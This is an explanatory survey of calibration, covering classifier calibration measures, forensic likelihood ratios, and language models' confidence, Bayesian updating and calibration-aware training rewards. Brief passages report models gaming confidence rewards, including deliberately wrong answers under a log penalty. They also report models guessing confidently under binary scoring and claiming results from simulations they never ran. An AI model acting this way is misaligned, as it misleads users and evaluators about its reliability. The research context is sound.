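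No test can detect every kind of miscalibration. For example, a classifier's accuracy could alternate between 60% and 100% with each tiny step in confidence around 0.8. If no two test images have the same confidence, the results look like those of a classifier that is right 80% of the time. The theory behind T-Cal therefore assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, and a test needs more data when the changes are rougher.

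Lane reports that, for typical smooth errors, the better binned measures need at least 500 images to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%. This roughly fits the rule that chance variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting an error five times smaller takes 25 times as many images. Zhang and colleagues had only 202 images to fit their temperatures and about 1,800 to test them.

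### Proper scoring rules or calibration measures

Ferrer and Ramos argue that nobody should use calibration measures to judge or compare classifiers. They prefer the average penalty under a proper scoring rule, which reflects how good the users' decisions will be. Reporting accuracy alongside a calibration measure does not show which classifier is better if one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated.

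Their example uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compute cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. They then divide it by the cross-entropy of a classifier that always states the class frequencies, so lower scores are better. A recalibrated ResNet-20 scored 0.101. RepVGG-a2 scored 0.092 without recalibration, so its probabilities were better even though they were miscalibrated.

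Ferrer and Ramos would keep calibration measures only as a diagnostic during development. For this they propose calibration loss, which is how much the penalty falls when the developer adds a calibration transform. For RepVGG-a2 the penalty fell from 0.092 to 0.074, so miscalibration caused about 20% of the original penalty. Cllr-cal is a special case in which the transform is PAV, fitted to the test data. Ferrer and Ramos prefer to fit the transform to other data or by cross-validation, in which each part of the test set gets a transform fitted to the remaining parts. This avoids Cllr-cal's upward bias.

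Calibration loss can miss miscalibration that the transform cannot fix. For another network, tested on a similar collection with 100 classes, calibration loss was 0.8% of the penalty, while expected calibration error was 0.056. Ferrer and Ramos suggest that expected calibration error may exaggerate the problem because it ignores 99 of the classes, but also that their transform may have been unable to fix the problem. The second explanation is plausible, because expected calibration error was still 0.050 after the transform.

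Their argument is convincing for choosing between classifiers, but less so for their further claim that reporting calibration has no practical role when nobody can change the system. A doctor who knows that the system's 0.9 means 0.7 can allow for it, and an overall penalty does not provide that information. Lane adds that calibration matters when users combine the outputs of several systems. If two independent LRs are each three times too high, their product is nine times too high.

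In Ferrer and Ramos's results, RepVGG-a2 made about a third fewer errors than the recalibrated ResNet-20. But when the classifiers could decline to answer, and declining counted as a tenth of an error, their average scores were almost the same, 0.309 and 0.311 on a scale where lower is better and 1 means no better than ignoring the images. Recalibration reduced RepVGG-a2's score to 0.239. A buyer given both the penalty and the calibration loss would know that the better classifier still needs adjusting.

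### More than two classes

Cross-entropy works unchanged for problems with many classes and, averaged over enough images, covers the whole list of probabilities. With more than two classes, a single LR cannot express the evidence, so each class gets its own likelihood, and only the ratios between these likelihoods matter. Dividing each output probability by that class's share of the training data recovers the likelihoods.

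Suppose a network outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes that made up 60%, 20% and 20% of its training data. The likelihoods are in the ratio 1 to 1.5 to 0.5. The first class has the highest probability, but the evidence favours the second, which would have a probability of 0.5 if all three classes were equally common.

Noé and colleagues extend the definition of calibrated LRs to this case. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the stated likelihoods, and let fᵢ be the density of that whole list of outputs when Hᵢ is true. The system is calibrated if

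fᵢ/fⱼ = Lᵢ/Lⱼ for every pair of hypotheses and every list that it outputs.

This corresponds to joint calibration of the probabilities. Noé and colleagues turn the likelihoods into a vector of log-ratios, with one fewer coordinate than there are hypotheses. Applying Bayes' rule then again means adding the vector for the evidence to the vector for the prior. The result about normal distributions also carries over. If the vectors of a calibrated system are normally distributed under one hypothesis, they are under all of them.

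*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues, 2025) shows how forensic scientists might use such a classifier. Fourteen people carried four iPhones while doing 19 activities, such as climbing stairs, riding a tram, dragging a heavy object and punching. The phones logged steps, floors climbed and other measurements, which the researchers combined into one-minute intervals. For each pair of activities, they trained a classifier, calibrated its output by logistic regression, divided the resulting odds by the training odds, and capped extreme LRs with the method described for glass. The LRs were useful for 167 of the 171 pairs when tested on people not in the training data.

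McCarthy and colleagues fitted the calibration transform to the classifier's training data. Ferrer and Ramos advise against this because a classifier usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so the transform may make the LRs too extreme. The caps limit how extreme the LRs can get, but they don't correct for fitting the transform to the training data.

An investigator may not know which two activities to compare, so McCarthy and colleagues also built a version that considers many activities at once and produces a timeline. This version uses the classifier's scores directly as likelihoods, without dividing them by each activity's share of the training data. Unless the training data are balanced, this favours the more common activities. If the training data contained nine times as many minutes of tram rides as of dragging an object, a minute of data that fits both equally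 well would get a score nine times as high for the tram ride.

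## Language models: stated confidence and response to evidence

An image classifier outputs a probability for every class, but a language model outputs probabilities only for the next token (a word or part of a word) in its text. If someone asks it which of two drugs is safer, it doesn't directly output the probability that its answer is right. Researchers obtain one either from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or by asking the model to state its confidence. Measuring how strongly the model responds to a piece of evidence requires a separate test.

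### Token confidence and stated confidence

Token confidence is based on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 in this example. Neither number necessarily matches how often such answers are right. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, points out that these probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "It is Paris", each wording gets a probability of 0.5, even though both give the same answer.

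A prompt can elicit a model's stated confidence by asking for an answer and the probability that it is correct. This requires only the model's text output. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method that starts the stated number with "0." and averages the ten possible next digits, weighted by their token probabilities.

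Evaluators check either kind of confidence by asking questions with known answers, marking each response right or wrong, and applying the measures used for classifiers, such as expected calibration error. Kim and Kang (2026) did this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* for five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested on four question sets. To measure token probabilities, they kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it.

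| Confidence | Expected calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token methods have almost the same average calibration error, but their errors are mostly in opposite directions. After the bare question, token confidence averaged 0.149 and was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above their accuracy in all 20. In 8 combinations, this change of context reversed whether token or stated confidence was better calibrated, so a claim that one kind is better means little without the exact prompt.

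*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Kim and Kang also supplied answers for their models to rate, and the stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

The calibration of a model's stated confidence also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and in English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, while in English the two were about equal. A user who has learned how far to trust a model's stated confidence in English cannot assume that the same trust is justified in another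 language.

### Calibration after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that post-training worsened calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) recount in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Some newer models at the time were still better calibrated than their predecessors. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers with an average token probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time for GPT-4 and 55% of the time for GPT-3.5.

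Later work suggests that the damage depends on the kind of post-training. Next-token prediction minimises the logarithmic penalty, a proper scoring rule, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models trained only this way are well calibrated, even with a billion parameters or fewer. The paper also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained further on example responses, again with a proper rule, were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimization. This method trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones and does not use a proper rule.

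The paper also found that a model can become poorly calibrated when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Its explanation is that a model is calibrated when the probabilities of the possible answers are settled before it starts to write, and with long reasoning they often are not.

Results from three versions of a small model are weak evidence about the commercial models of 2026, and the developers of those models publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

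### Implied likelihood ratios

Like a classifier's output, a language model's confidence mixes the evidence with a prior. To isolate the evidence, one asks for the probability of H1 before the evidence (p₀) and after it (p₁) and divides the odds:

implied LR = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)].

This is Bayes' rule solved for the LR, and its logarithm is Good's weight of evidence.

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 clinicians had already judged, and ran each case 100 times. In one case, GPT-4 estimated the probability that a patient's heart was short of blood. Its median estimate was 3% before a positive stress test and 69% after it. The odds rose from 0.031 to 2.23, an implied likelihood ratio of 72.

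| | Before the test | After a positive test | Implied LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 69% | 72 |
| Clinicians | 10% | 70% | 21 |
| Scientific reference | 1% to 4% | 2% to 11% | 2 to 3 |

GPT-4 and the clinicians ended at almost the same probability, but GPT-4 started in the right range, so its error came entirely from how strongly it weighted the evidence. In the pneumonia case, GPT-4 misjudged both the prior and the evidence. Its prior odds were 4 to 8 times too high, and it moved from 72% to 95%, an implied LR of 7.4, when the reference probabilities imply about 2.6.

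The fifth case was a textbook problem that supplied all the figures. GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 2%, while the clinicians' median was 95%. A model can therefore calculate well with an LR but estimate the LR of a real test poorly. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the later model o1-preview came closer to the reference range on the stress test but otherwise did about as well as GPT-4.

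Newer studies use invented problems in which the correct LRs are known exactly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify which of eight kinds a fictional protein was, using up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the probability distributions needed to calculate how likely each result was for each protein. Without intermediate reasoning, all five open models assigned the right protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian who chose their own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it were almost exact.

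In a harder version, where the likelihoods have no simple formula, models relying on reasoning alone sometimes reported results from simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct posterior when it could run code. As in GPT-4's fifth case, the prompt supplied everything that determines the LRs, so these results do not show whether the models can judge the strength of real-world evidence.

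A calibration transform can help when a model weighs evidence badly. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1-mini put nearly all its token probability on a state whose description literally matched two of the five clues, although the clues together favoured another state. A transform fitted to separate data reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's distribution and the correct posterior from 0.521 to 0.022, where 0 means the two are identical.

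Most everyday evidence has no known LR, so one can test little more than whether confidence moves in the right direction. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave 15 model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, short scenarios with one added sentence that made a conclusion more or less likely. On average, every set-up's confidence moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of the 15, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller when "Someone said that" introduced the sentence, which is reasonable because hearsay can be false. Jhang makes no claim about whether the movements were the right size. Percentage points would be a poor measure of size anyway, because a 16-point rise implies an LR of 1.9 when it starts at 50% and an LR of 6 when it starts at 80%.

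Rounding can distort implied LRs. A stated 99% can stand for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which means odds from 66 to 199, and a stated 100% makes the implied LR infinite. Tests therefore work best with priors near 50% and evidence of moderate strength.

The other is that a model may mishandle the prior rather than the evidence. A formula from 1980 by David Grether, which *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) applies to human subjects, separates the two errors:

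posterior odds = LR^α × (prior odds)^β.

An α below 1 means the model reacts too weakly to the evidence, and a β below 1 means it underweights the base rate. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and the prior odds are 1 to 100. The model then treats the prior odds as 1 to 10, so the posterior odds and the implied LR are both ten times too high, even though the model weighed the evidence correctly. Repeating the question at several priors distinguishes this error from a misweighting of the evidence.

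None of these studies tests whether implied LRs are calibrated in the sense used for voice or glass evidence. Such a test would need many real cases with known answers, such as patients with and without a disease. Matching a known LR in every case is a stricter requirement than calibration, which only requires a system to be right on average among the cases that get the same value.

### Coherence and calibration

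If nobody knows the correct LR, one can still compare the implied LR with the ratio of the model's own probabilities for the evidence under each hypothesis. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other under the rules of probability (coherence), not whether they match what happens in the world (calibration).

A model can be coherent without being calibrated. Suppose it starts at even odds that a patient is sick, puts the chance of a positive test at 90% for sick people and 0.9% for healthy ones, and moves to 99% after a positive result. These numbers are consistent with each other and imply a likelihood ratio of 100. But if 9% of healthy people actually test positive, the ratio should be 10.

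A model's probabilities can also be calibrated but inconsistent with each other. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A model is asked each day for the probability of rain. It gives 80% on half the days, and it rains on 80% of those. It gives 20% on the other half, and it rains on 20% of those. When asked in a separate chat for the probability that it will stay dry, the model always gives 50%. All these probabilities are calibrated, but on days when the model gives rain 80%, the two add up to 130%. Someone who sold the model a bet on each outcome at those prices, with a winning bet paying 1, would collect 1.30 and pay out 1 whatever the weather.

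Filbry and colleagues looked for sets of bets like this, known as Dutch books, in models' forecasts of real events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, more than half the sets of answers were incoherent for almost every model and rule they tested. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Much of the coherence therefore seems to come from having the earlier answers in context.

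GPT-4's medical estimates fail a coherence check that requires no reference values. Its median probability of heart trouble was 3% before a stress test, 69% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. The probability before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result, so it must lie between them, but 3% is below both. In at least some runs, the estimate must have risen after a negative result.

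Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested coherence using token probabilities alone. In one example, someone says they prefer reading social observers and then names a favourite author. The researchers calculated an LR from how probable that statement was for a fan of Shakespeare and for a fan of Jane Austen, and compared it with how far the statement shifted the odds between the two names. They made 6,460 such comparisons on models without post-training, the largest with about 15 billion parameters.

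The shifts were in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time, but they were too small. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the actual shift against the expected one was between 0.30 and 0.48, when it should be 1. At the larger Llama model's slope of 0.46, evidence with an LR of 100, calculated from the model's own likelihoods, changes the odds only about eightfold. Random errors in the measured LRs flatten the slope, so some of the shortfall may be an artefact. Larger models had a higher correlation between expected and actual shifts, but correlation does not detect errors of scale, since a model whose log-odds always moved half as far as they should would still have a correlation of 1.

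In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) used probabilities stated by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The stated posteriors were close to those implied by each model's own priors and likelihoods. But in at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. A posterior of 100% is coherent with that 0% figure, but the figure is false if even one nurse performs surgery.

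The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. It gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 trials in which it had already estimated those shares, but a median of 95% when it estimated them last. The order of material within a prompt can have a similar effect. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the possible states and found that the estimates stayed equivalent in only 70.8% and 81.3% of tests. A probability that depends on such details is hard to calibrate, because a transform fitted to one layout may not work for another.

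### Rewards for guessing and for honest confidence

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will, on average, outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is why models keep producing confident falsehoods after post-training.

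Deducting points for errors discourages guessing at low confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1 and 90% when c = 9. Training on this score teaches a model when to answer, but not what confidence to state.

For that, the reward has to include a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence q with each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on q. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

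p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best choice of q is p, the true probability. The reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the logarithmic penalty would not work as well here. If a model has probability p of being right and states that as its confidence, its average reward would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, so the model would do better to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on practical data sets did exploit the confidence part of some rewards.

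*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an even simpler reward for when the model chooses from a list. The reward is 1 if the chosen option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. If an option with a probability of 0.9 is right only 70% of the time, choosing it earns −0.2 on average, so training lowers its probability. The average reward reaches zero when the probability matches how often the option is right. On average, training on this reward has the same effect as training on the Brier score. The paper predicts that a plain reward of 1 or 0 would make the model overconfident.

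Training has improved calibration, though the results can still be poor. The fine-tuning method CalibSFT, from the paper on reading confidence from digit tokens, lowered the Brier score on unfamiliar kinds of questions from 0.312 to 0.228. Always stating 50% would score 0.25, so the model went from worse than that to slightly better. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score directly to the probabilities a model gives each confidence level from 0 to 100.

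Other researchers reward abstaining instead. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B the same full reward for admitting uncertainty as for a right answer. The model then abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest was 40%, up from 22% on the questions it had attempted before. It still gave wrong answers to about 27% of all questions. A smaller reward for abstaining makes a model answer more often, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

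### Hallucination rates

The firm Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted measure of guessing. Its test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and models may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

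Models with the same knowledge can have very different hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their rates were 64% and 81%. These rates describe how readily a model guesses. The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so 81% is not the share of GPT-5's answers that were wrong.

The hallucination rates also don't measure whether stated confidence is accurate. The figures above imply that Grok 4 was right on about 50% of the questions it attempted, and GPT-5 on about 44%. With the same hallucination rates, both models would have been perfectly calibrated if Grok 4 had stated 50% confidence in every answer and GPT-5 had stated 44%, but badly overconfident if both had stated 95%.

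A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Suppose a model attempts 40 out of 100 questions, gets 30 right and states 99% confidence each time. Its hallucination rate is 14% (10 wrong answers out of the 70 questions it didn't answer correctly), but its confidence is 24 points too high. A model can also get a low rate by answering very few questions. On the ranking published by Artificial Analysis, the small model MiniCPM5-1B has a rate of 1%.

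The firm's overall index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and abstentions score zero. A model with calibrated confidence would therefore maximise its score by answering whenever its confidence is above 50%, and some of those answers would be wrong. To check whether a model's confidence is calibrated, evaluators would have to record a probability with every answer. They would also need answers to the questions on which the model would otherwise abstain, because without them the test would leave out most of the low end of the confidence scale.
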